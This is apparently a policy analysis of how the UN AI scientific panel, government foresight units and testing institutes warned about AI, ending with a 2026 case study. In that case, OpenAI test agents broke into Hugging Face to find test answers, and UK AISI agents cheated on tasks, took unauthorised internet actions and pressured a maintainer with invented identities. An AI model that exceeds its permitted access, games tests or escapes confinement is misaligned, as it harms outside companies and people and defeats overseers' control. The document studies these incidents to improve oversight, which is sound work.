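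More money from the UN itself would reduce the problem but is unlikely. On the day of the launch, Guterres complained that member states do not always pay their contributions in full or on time. Twelve days earlier, Bengio had asked the governments at his briefing to help pay for more in-person meetings. Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can trace one government's money to a particular piece of work.

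The dispute sharpened in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Donors with money in a company can gain or lose from what the panel writes about it. This gives them a motive to interfere, but doesn't show that they changed anything the panel wrote. If the panel had published in July the amounts and conditions of its funding and the relevant interests, readers could have judged the allegation.

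Governments disagreed about how far to keep themselves out of the panel, but widely agreed that it needed protection from large technology companies. Even so, four of the 40 members work mainly for American firms: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the panel can insulate itself under these conditions, and notes that some such firms have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Another member, Andrei Neznamov, works for the Russian bank Sberbank, which also develops AI models.

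Because the panel negotiates towards a broad consensus, a few determined members can soften a sentence about their industry, even though four people cannot outvote 36. But excluding company researchers altogether would deprive the panel of people who understand the workings of the most capable models better than most academics do. The panel should instead disclose members' interests to readers and keep members away from passages about their own employers.

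The panel requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It has not published the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues describe what other international bodies do:

- The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

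They recommend publishing itemised disclosures for each member and having a committee that can tell a member to stand aside. On 19 June the European Union asked the co-chairs how they manage conflicts of interest in practice and how they keep members' employers out of internal discussions. Ressa had already acknowledged in her opening remarks that the panel felt the pull of governments and of an industry that funds much of the field. She said its members had to stay vigilant, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

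The third concern is the secretariat. Oweke writes that governments did not want to place it in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy goals. They preferred to draw on the many UN agencies that work on AI, and to limit them all to administrative help. That office nonetheless coordinates the secretariat and raises its funds, while agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union supply staff. Three people from the United Nations University help draft and edit, and answer to the panel on content.

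That last arrangement protects the text from direct orders, but a panel inside the United Nations may still be inclined to view the UN favorably. The preliminary report suggests that a Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres "may help" countries that lack computing power, and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between developers and governments. Both ideas may be good, but the panel's mandate requires it to avoid prescribing policy, and these passages come close to supporting the UN's own plans.

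Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticises the fund on the grounds that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. The panel makes much the same point elsewhere in its report, so its praise for the fund looks less carefully considered than the rest.

### Too much about the frontier, too little about people?

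Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel's report emphasizes frontier models and catastrophic risk and gives much less attention to the widespread harms of existing systems. They suspect that this reflects the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They also think the panel should have built on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's regulations on algorithms and generative AI, instead of dwelling on the shortcomings of untested frameworks.

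The contents page only partly supports the complaint. The panel summarises the evidence under eight headings. Three concern the most capable systems: the speed of progress, the few firms that train frontier models, and AI agents. The other five concern unequal access, countries' ability to influence AI, the conditions that make AI useful, false information, and human rights. The launch press release gave a darker and narrower picture than the report. In it, Bengio warned of catastrophic harm, and Ressa spoke of risks to "our species".

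Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they ask for the panel's method. The panel explains how it formed its working groups, but not how it ranked the dangers. If members disagree about whether deepfakes or uncontrollable agents deserve more attention, governments should know who decided and on what basis.

Another criticism concerns the panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this with earlier official wording. In 2019 the OECD wrote of "human-defined objectives" and of systems that people design to operate with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea of design in 2024, and the panel's definition leaves it out again. Salvaggio argues that this makes AI seem to come from nowhere, so readers ask what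 a system can do but not who built it that way. He attributes the wording partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk.

Other parts of the report are much clearer about responsibility than the definition is. The panel writes that private firms decide about training data, safeguards and release, and that the persuasive power of AI is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. At the launch, Bengio told reporters that AI is not "some God-given thing". The definition still deserves correction because lawmakers copy definitions. Salvaggio's comparison shows that the EU took much of its own definition from the OECD.

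A more serious problem is that the panel relies heavily on what AI companies publish, despite warning about companies that design the tests of their own models. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives an example. A box in the panel's report on dangerous cyber capabilities bases its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model on three documents. Two come from Anthropic, and the third is a post by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which took part in Anthropic's security project. The report's reference list confirms the origin of all three.

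The blog is wrong that the record stops at 7 April, the date of Anthropic's announcement, because Mozilla's post dates from May. It also undervalues Mozilla's evidence, since Mozilla used a model to repair its own browser and so has first-hand knowledge that Anthropic's marketing staff lack. But its broader point is right. The panel cannot test models, and it has few sources on the newest ones that have no stake in the answer. It should at least mark which claims come from developers.

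### The panel as an early-warning system

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes itself as a global "early-warning system", and its coverage is good enough for that role in most fields. It is strong on companies, chips and money, and on use and harm in society, where it covers countries that other assessments barely mention. Its account of law and international politics is fair, and includes the weak position of countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services. It adds little on model capabilities to what Bengio's other team and the institutes offer.

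The panel knows less about what developers do internally. It cites published findings about this private work, namely reports that developers use AI to write 75 percent of their new code, and tests in which agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours. The panel does not cover armed forces at all, and cannot do so without a new resolution.

The panel's expertise is broad but uneven. Few groups combine so much knowledge of machine learning with experience from Burkina Faso, Brazil and Pakistan. The panel has less expertise in economics, although labour and productivity are among the largest gaps it admits. Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is the only member whose published profile describes a career in economics. Members have no right to see unreleased models or internal test results. Those who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind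 or Meta may know things the public does not, but their employers would presumably object to them sharing this information.

The panel was surprisingly fast. It published its report no more than two months after its latest data, about as quickly as Bengio's team manages with an established staff and a longer timetable. But the panel's figures ended in May, and in June, before the launch, American export controls on Mythos and Fable forced Anthropic to switch off both models worldwide for 18 days. Reporters at the launch asked about the shutdown, and one asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio repeated that recommendations were outside the panel's role.

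The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, scheduled for May 2027 in New York according to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Until then, early warning depends on the panel's thematic briefs. The first was published unedited on 21 September in response to a security breach. Oweke points out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny for the sake of speed is reasonable, provided that readers can tell a provisional warning from a settled finding.

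The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a more regular schedule, in which each working group would publish a report every half-year and an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. Groups would release their drafts as soon as they approved them, without waiting for the full panel. Under that plan, seven groups could each have watched one part of the field all year. The members might have struggled to keep up, since they have other jobs and already had two or three meetings a week.

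The panel's findings reach governments quickly. Guterres sent the preliminary report to every member state on the morning of its release, and the UN published the executive summary in its six official languages. The full text appeared on the panel's website in English and French, which will slow down officials who read neither language and need more than the summary.

Planned topics for future briefs include the environment, child safety, and whether governance instruments work. In June, the European Union suggested nine topics, including education, labour markets and cybersecurity. All of these are worth studying, but governments have discussed them for years. The panel has not announced a routine for collecting faint signals from its 40 members and passing them on, although few groups are better placed to notice such signals in so many countries.

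## Do government foresight units notice AI developments early, and does anyone act?

Government foresight units are small teams that study how the future might differ from the present and help departments prepare. Horizon scanning is already part of their job, whereas the testing institutes and the scientific panels would have to add it. The units cover subjects as different as housing, antibiotics and war, so they could notice effects of AI in areas that AI specialists do not follow. But their publications on AI have mostly described developments that the press had already covered, and the clearest case of a government using their work came when it was preparing for a summit.

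### A scan from start to finish

In 2024, Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, published *Disruptions on the Horizon*, a broad scan that lists 35 events or conditions the country might need to prepare for. One of them is about AI.

Staff first collected signals by reading the literature, interviewing experts, talking to policymakers and holding workshops with foresight practitioners. They asked what was changing in society, what was driving the change, and what it could lead to.

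They then kept only the disruptions that were plausible in the coming years and could significantly affect Canadian society. They described each one in the present tense, as if it had already happened. In "Artificial intelligence runs wild", AI develops rapidly and people use it everywhere, but society cannot keep up and few people understand where or how it operates.

Next they grouped the 35 disruptions under society, economy, environment, politics and geopolitics, and health. Technology had no heading, so staff had to file a change in AI under one of its effects. A laboratory development that had not yet affected anyone would have been hard to place.

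Policy Horizons surveyed about 500 people inside and outside the federal government, who scored each disruption from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. They also estimated when each disruption could happen and which others it would make more likely. Staff averaged the answers and ranked the disruptions by likelihood and impact together.

"Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth and was expected in six years, or about 2030. It ranked tenth for likelihood and outside the top ten for impact. Two disruptions involving AI ranked higher. People being unable to tell what is true ranked first and was expected in three years, and cyberattacks that disable critical infrastructure ranked fourth and were expected in four.

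Finally, staff reported the results as a map of all 35 disruptions and a short discussion of the top ten. They added eight "underanticipated" disruptions that they thought respondents had underrated, such as civil war in the United States. None of the eight was mainly about AI. The report also gives departments questions to work through, including who should prepare for each disruption.

The method is clear and cheap, but averaging works poorly for AI. The average estimate for each of the 35 disruptions was at least three but less than ten years away. Averages tend towards the middle of a scale, so a few specialists who expected something next year would have had little effect on the result. The date for AI already looks late, given how many people were using it by 2026. But the disruption is described so loosely that one reader could say it happened in 2024 and another that it never will.

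An annual scan would let staff correct such estimates. The Canadian government's publications catalogue lists *Disruptions on the horizon* as an annual report but shows only the 2024 issue.

### Whom the units serve

The British routine is quicker. Staff at the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, scan for new technology every week, according to the OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025). They go through journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, charity reports, white papers and selected social media, and attend conferences where they can. They look for patterns and shortlist the signals that seem most important for policy. A wider group of analysts reviews the shortlist and can put an item into an early warning brief for senior policymakers.

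A technology that needs a closer look gets a "rapid technology assessment", a short account that outside experts review. The office is also building a list of weak signals, to be ranked by how likely each is to surprise the government. A quick weekly search followed by closer study of a few items is a good example of Etzioni's mixed scanning.

Units elsewhere have different places in government:

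| Unit | Place | Independence | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government Office for Science | Science department, under the chief scientific adviser | Low | Ministers and officials |
| Policy Horizons Canada | Federal civil service | Low, but its reports need not reflect the government's views | Federal decision-makers |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Prime Minister's Office | Low | Senior civil servants |
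| Finland's foresight bodies | Prime Minister's Office and parliament | High for the fund Sitra, lower for the rest | Government and members of parliament |
| OECD Strategic Foresight Unit | Office of the Secretary-General | High towards any one government, lower towards the members together | Member governments |

Finland spreads foresight work most widely. A Government Foresight Group of experts helps prepare a national report on the future and each ministry's futures review. Parliament has a Committee for the Future, which discusses these matters with the government. Sitra, a public fund financed by its own endowment, reports directly to parliament. If a minister ignored a warning, opposition members could still hear of it and ask questions.

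In Finland, according to the OECD, foresight works best when it is part of ministries' existing work, and a central body that controls it too tightly risks becoming slow and out of touch. A single national office for scanning AI would face the same risk, because the health ministry will probably notice AI changing hospitals before a central team does.

Singapore, by contrast, has put its centre close to the top of government, where it can reach the most senior officials quickly. The OECD's unit is similarly placed within an international organisation. Kierzenkowski (2026), in *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics*, lists the unit's three priorities as strengthening foresight within the OECD, supporting governments' own foresight, and applying foresight to global policy debates. The unit therefore spends much of its effort helping others to scan.

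In 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the country's best-known foresight unit, the Strategic Futures Group, and accused it of pursuing a political agenda. The group was part of the National Intelligence Council, which advises the director, and wrote *Global Trends*, a public report issued every four years on the world some 20 years ahead. The Office of Technology Assessment had defenders in both parties who could force a vote on its closure, a protection that a unit inside an intelligence agency lacks.

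### What the units wrote about AI, and when

Foresight units were writing about AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Government Office for Science published a report in 2016 on what AI could mean for decision-making, including how government might use it. The last edition of *Global Trends*, in 2021, forecast that AI would reach almost every part of life by 2040. Both reports got the general direction right but gave officials little reason to think AI would become urgent within a few years.

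The Government Office for Science finished a rapid assessment of AI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and published a summary at the end of March. *Rapid Technology Assessment* (2023) covers the difficulty of explaining decisions made by models with billions of parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside the model. The assessment was quick, but it did not give early warning. In the office's *Building a shared understanding of emerging technologies* (2023), staff give AI as their example of a technology that everyone already knew was important.

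At about the same time, in March 2023, the OECD's AI and foresight units invited a small group from industry and universities to a closed workshop, where OECD staff could ask leading technologists about future risks. This is a sensible way to learn about developers' internal work, because people will often say in private what their employers would not publish, but it also lets companies decide what governments hear.

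The OECD then set up an Expert Group on AI Futures to study the long-term effects of AI. Through research, discussion and a survey of its members, the group identified 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to a summary of its fifth meeting that the OECD published in August 2024. The group cut each list to ten. The resulting OECD report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, came out in November 2024, well over a year after the group began.

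The group chose well in making increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks a priority risk, since by the summer of 2026 the US government was restricting models because of their cyber abilities. But it had to leave out 28 risks, and those may be more useful for early warning than the ones it published.

The AI Safety Summit of November 2023 gave British foresight staff an unusually attentive audience. The Government Office for Science worked from April to September on a paper about the risks of future frontier models, and thanked more than 50 experts for help "often with unreasonable deadlines". It also wrote scenarios for AI in 2030. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* warns that experts reviewed them quickly, that the writers might have missed some evidence, and that parts could soon be out of date. The writers left out any largely favourable future, so a department could use the scenarios to look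 for dangers but not to test a plan for benefiting from AI.

The office says it published that first set in April 2025, 17 months after the summit. In June 2026 it replaced the set with *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026). Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the new scenarios, which range from slow progress that causes less disruption than expected to progress that takes off. This time the office worked with the science department and the UK AI Security Institute. That should have made the scenarios better informed, but it also means the two British scanners now share some assumptions.

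Policy Horizons Canada took longer. Its *Foresight on AI* (2025) sets out ten "insights", each describing the present, possible futures and their implications. Several deal with subjects that a testing institute would not cover. One is that AI agents could ruin the business model of free websites by reading pages for users, who would then never see the advertisements. Another is that data about children could shape their lives as adults.

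Parts of the report were already out of date when it came out in February 2025. It named GPT-4 Turbo as the model that people considered the most powerful, although OpenAI had released a successor nine months earlier. Its figures on cybersecurity incidents and deepfake fraud were from 2022. This would matter little to a reader interested in children's privacy, but a reader who wanted to know how close open models were to the best closed ones would have received an outdated answer.

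A second report, Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), followed a year later. It turns 20 insights into four scenarios, with comic strips and invented documents dated 2035. In one strip, a father asks his AI assistant to find a pizza coupon and discovers that it has traded his biometric data for it. Such stories help officials with no technical training see what an agent with too much freedom might do, but they don't help them prepare for the next quarter.

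The units' best recent contribution may be the four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which the International AI Safety Report adopted. Kierzenkowski, the head of foresight work quoted above, co-wrote the paper with specialists in AI policy. Other horizon scanners used the scenarios, but it is harder to find a minister who changed a decision because of them.

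### What 129 scanning exercises looked for

The OECD's 2026 review of 129 scanning exercises compares methods and identifies technologies that matter for policy. Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute that studies innovation, gathered 64 openly available technology scans for the review and helped sort the organisations that scan into types, according to its *Scan of scans*. The review covers how governments scan, so it cannot show how often their warnings came true.

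The OECD highlights advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, which it links to security, resilience and sustainability. AI appears in its summary mainly as a tool for analysing signals. One plausible reason is that horizon scanners look for emerging technologies, and by 2020 AI no longer seemed to qualify. If so, governments have a gap to close, because a unit may drop AI from its scan as a familiar subject even though the newest developments within it are unfamiliar.

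The OECD also calls for robust standards and more collaboration between countries. Common standards would let a small country reuse another's scan, as the network of testing institutes hopes to do with model evaluations. But collaboration on scanning, unlike collaboration on testing, carries the risk that every government will rely on the same list and miss whatever is not on it.

### Using AI to scan

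Foresight practitioners increasingly use AI themselves. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), by the World Economic Forum and OECD, reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 practitioners in 55 countries. About two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those, 69 percent used it to analyse or group trends, 63 percent to develop scenarios and 60 percent for horizon scanning.

Most users relied on AI for simple jobs such as gathering and summarising documents, which sped up their work by about 10 to 15 percent. A smaller group used it to criticise their ideas and suggest scenarios. Very few had built it into the whole process, with agents that collected documents and detected signals automatically. When users described the main benefit, 39 percent mentioned saving time and only 7 percent mentioned better or broader work.

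Respondents said that AI relied on existing knowledge and struggled with the part of the job that matters most here, spotting unknown or unlikely developments. Some worried that it drew mainly on historical, Western and English-language sources. Someone who relied on such a tool for scanning could read far more and still find only what many people had already written about.

The survey's respondents belonged to the professional networks of the World Economic Forum, the OECD and the Dubai Future Foundation, so they were probably more interested in new methods than most officials. They described their own experience and did not test the tools against one another. Developers have since replaced the models the respondents used, so the complaints about quality may be more outdated than the other findings.

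The gap between sectors is likely to last longer. Only 53 percent of public-sector respondents thought they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93 percent in the private sector. Officials often cannot put confidential documents into commercial tools, and many said their leaders resisted the change. A government unit could therefore be slower to spot a development than the companies it watches.

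Scanning AI has a further difficulty that scanning other fields does not, because the tools that respondents used most came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, companies that a scan of the field has to cover. No one has shown that these tools play down news about their makers, but a unit that depends on them should check its results with a tool from a different developer and keep people reading the sources.

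Some governments have built their own tools. Germany's research ministry has a dashboard that tracks publications, patents, start-ups and venture capital for more than 90 technologies, and is developing a "radar" that uses AI to find new ones. Japan's science policy institute also surveys a network of about 1,700 experts about weak signals. Surveys are slower but can pick up developments that nobody has written about yet.

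### How often scans turn out to be right

Few horizon scanners check how their old predictions turned out. A group of conservation scientists led by William Sutherland did, and their review is a useful test because they had published a fixed list ten years earlier.

The annual scan for conservation issues began after conservationists failed to anticipate the effects of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union took similar steps. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental effects, and the possible harm became clear only later. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall thinking that they could have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking. From 2009 they brought specialists together every year to score possible issues and publish a short list.

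Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, traced the 15 topics on the 2009 list through scientific papers and news reports. Five seemed to have had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental monitoring with mobile sensors. Six had moderate effects, one had little, and three had not emerged. Eleven of the 15 therefore had at least moderate effects within a decade, a good result for issues that were little known when the group chose them. Twelve conservation organisations had also become more aware of most of the topics and more involved in them.

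The figures have limits. Several reviewers had helped run the scan, so they were judging their own choices. Papers and news reports measure attention, which the scan itself may have increased. Most importantly, the review tracked only the topics on the list, not the important issues the group had missed. A group could do well on this measure by choosing only safe topics, although the three topics that never emerged suggest this group took some risks.

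The organisers' advice to be specific applies to AI. Successful issues were usually specific, such as invasive lionfish spreading through the Atlantic, and vague ones were difficult to act on. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" is vague. A 2024 scan could instead have listed "a leading developer withholds a model because of its cyber abilities", which anyone could check and a cybersecurity agency could plan for.

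The group ranks topics by median score, which reduces bias by keeping a few extreme scores from distorting the result. But like the UN panel's search for consensus, this method gives little weight to a lone specialist.

The exercise also had a total budget of only £9,000 a year, and the organisers often spent less. They had particular trouble finding participants with a good grasp of the whole range of new technologies, which would be a more serious problem for a scan about AI. The organisers of an AI scan could also assess its results much sooner than after ten years, since a year is long enough for many of its topics to succeed or fail.

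### Why warnings go unused

The Government Office for Science paid for a study of this problem, School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021). The researchers compared eight countries through a literature review and interviews, and held a workshop with leading practitioners. They found that foresight had less influence than it could have in most governments, even those that had practised it for years.

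Before 2020, for example, many foresight exercises had identified a pandemic as a major risk, but governments did not build the implications into policy or keep their attention on them. Governments had no one whose job was to act on the warnings.

The study attributes the problem to the pressure of daily business and a lack of incentives to think far ahead. A minister who prepares for a disaster that never comes gets no credit. Foresight teams also struggle to prove their value, because the results of their work appear years later and have many other causes. Officials who are short of money can therefore cut the team without visible loss.

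No country does everything well, but the better systems have several habits in common:

- They involve policymakers in the scanning itself, so that officials feel some responsibility for the results.
- They have a central unit near the head of government and further staff in departments.
- They produce a few regular publications that all departments use as a starting point.
- They train officials in foresight and have senior people who defend it.
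- Some use laws to require long-term thinking.

Wales has gone furthest with legislation. A 2015 act requires public bodies to consider the long term, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and monitors their progress. This provides an office that can receive warnings, which most systems lack. A similar rule for AI could require a named minister to answer each serious warning within a fixed time, even if only to say that no action was needed.

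The School of International Futures advises organisations on foresight, so it had a reason to place the fault with those who ignore warnings. Its evidence that foresight works is also thin. It notes, for instance, that Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other countries, but Singapore also had large financial reserves. Practitioners were less likely to mention another explanation, that many warnings are too vague to use. For example, a health minister who read in 2019 that a pandemic was possible at some point would not have learned when to buy masks.

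Policy Horizons' reports on AI offer no specific policy guidance, and the Government Office for Science says its AI scenarios are not a statement of policy. Such disclaimers help civil servants publish uncomfortable ideas without embarrassing ministers, but they also make the ideas easier for everyone else to ignore.

The 2023 summit shows that governments use foresight when they already need it for an event. The government had a date and a guest list and needed a shared account of the risks, so the office's experts worked to a deadline and delegates had a reason to read the results. Ministers did not need persuading that the subject mattered. Horizon scanners could time unrequested warnings for meetings already in officials' diaries.

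### What the units could add to a watch on AI

Foresight units are strongest on use and harm in society, one of the six fields that a scan of advanced AI needs to cover. Policy Horizons has written about privacy, bias, childhood, trust and relationships with AI companions, often from the point of view of ordinary people. Units also routinely deal with law and international politics, although they rarely follow AI treaties and regulations in detail. The OECD's foresight staff can draw on colleagues who track investment to cover companies and money. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* covers very large deals and US dominance.

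Defence ministries also have foresight units, which could examine how AI might change warfare, a subject the UN panel has to leave out. Britain's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre studies the future of the armed forces, takes part in discussions across government and works with allies. The public will see only some of its conclusions, but a government with such a unit already has staff whose job is to think about these changes.

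The units are weakest on model capabilities and on what developers do internally. None of the ten insights that Policy Horizons published in 2025 was about AI speeding up AI research. Foresight staff are mostly generalists and have no right to see unreleased models or companies' test results. The British office's work with the UK AI Security Institute is a sensible remedy because each has what the other lacks, and other countries with a testing institute could copy it.

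The units differ more in independence than in expertise. Most are part of the civil service and write for the government that pays them, so it is awkward for them to warn that its AI policy is failing. Sitra is the best protected, because its funding does not depend on an annual budget and it answers to parliament. The OECD's unit can more easily criticise a trend than a member state. Unlike the testing institutes, the units do not depend on AI companies for access, so they could write freely about developers if they knew more about them.

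How quickly foresight units alert a government depends on which of their products it reads. The British office scans every week and can warn senior officials soon afterwards, which is faster than any of the scientific assessments. Its briefs are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they mentioned a development before the newspapers did. The office could easily settle the question by releasing its AI briefs after a year, with their original dates.

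## What did each institution say before and after the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. The breach is a test of every candidate institution except the Office of Technology Assessment, which is defunct. Several of the others had warned about AI agents that break rules, but none of them detected the breach. Hugging Face detected it itself, and most of the explanation of what happened came from OpenAI and two groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate.

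### The breach and its dates

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to find their full ability. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems on their own from start to finish.

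| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI's models carry out the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it, without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that the models were its own. The UK institute reports that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat |
| 28 July | The UK institute discovers that agents in its own tests have targeted real people |
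| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two outside groups publish theirs |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its first thematic brief |

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the breach to 9 July, but the models reached Hugging Face's own servers only on 11 July. The UN panel's brief came 67 days after the first disclosure.

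### Who had warned

Of the public warnings, Yoshua Bengio's came closest to describing the breach. On 20 February, at a discussion of the second *International AI Safety Report*, he said a key emerging risk was agents that work for long periods, have access to login credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises the session, in which the UK institute's director also took part. OpenAI's agents fit all of this description. But the report's reassuring judgement about loss of control had given governments little reason to hurry.

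The UN panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, eight days before the intrusion began. The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw quoted its most relevant sentence: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." As evidence, the panel cited laboratory cases in which AI systems had overridden safety instructions to avoid being shut down. By then OpenAI's agents had been breaking rules in the company's private systems for weeks, and the panel had no right to information about this.

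Before the breach, UK AISI's published warnings were mainly about what models could do. Its *Trends Report* measured gains in cyber skills, which showed governments that models could soon carry out a serious attack, but not whether a model would attack an outside company without being asked to.

Early in 2026, the US centre asked the public for advice on the security of AI agents. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, replied on 9 March with *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026). The request was not a warning, but it showed that the US centre had decided early to look closely at a subject that turned out to matter.

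Foresight units had published the vaguest warnings. For example, Policy Horizons Canada's "Artificial intelligence runs wild" did not give anyone a reason to check how a developer ran its tests.

No government could have learned from these warnings which company to question or what to ask. Better access under the existing agreements might not have helped, because the testing institutes focus on models that companies intend to sell. The model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

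### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July and stopped it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software, which uses AI to separate real threats from routine noise, connected the signs of the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days.

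Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that the US centre had assessed about a week earlier. Governments learned from Hugging Face that safeguards meant to stop attackers had also slowed down a defender.

In its 21 July post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This is accurate but leaves out the order of events. A security alert prompted OpenAI's investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and staff made the connection on 20 July.

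OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and exchanging unauthorised messages in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The earliest sign was therefore lost inside OpenAI, where no outside scanner could see it.

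Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving internal models, and that the new state laws in California, Illinois and New York probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face told law enforcement voluntarily. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's science director, was monitoring the situation.

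### The UK institute's statement and its own incident

The UK institute published its findings on cheating the same day as OpenAI's admission, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). It had tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks, with 475 runs for each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

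In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI counted as cheating any action that the rules forbade or that fell outside the task, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking a computer that was not the target. More capable models did not cheat more often, so the institute thinks training methods matter more than raw ability. When testers asked the models about their behaviour, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute counted attempts with a monitoring program that can miss some, so the true rates may be higher.

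One case closely resembled the breach at OpenAI. A mistake in the set-up had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems, setting off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute concedes that it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

The statement does not mention Hugging Face, and the institute must have run its tests before it knew of OpenAI's role. The statement was still a useful warning because it showed that the problem affected more than one company's models. A short public note about the alert at the time would have given other testers a specific reason to check their own systems, possibly before 9 July.

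The institute itself did not act on the warning quickly enough. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project, who refused its malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape. It ended the tests within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour had begun.

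In its *Incident Report*, AISI admits that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The agents began misbehaving on 25 July, four days after the institute had published its own findings and OpenAI had admitted its part in the breach. If the institute did not change its own practice within four days of publishing its warning, a ministry that only received a copy would probably not have done so either. The institute has since tightened its controls, and it published an update on the changes on 1 October.

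### Who explained it

OpenAI first understood the breach mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has updated monthly. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

The 38-page technical report of 26 August gave the evidence for this change of view. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but some had read about the test online and wrote that it also checked the method, so they kept trying for days. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

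METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate investigation on the same day. It is the best independent account of the agents' behaviour, although it depended on access from OpenAI. No government body or scientific assessment published comparable work.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came next, 26 days later, with *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The paper explains the event to governments using facts that others had found, drawing on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any.

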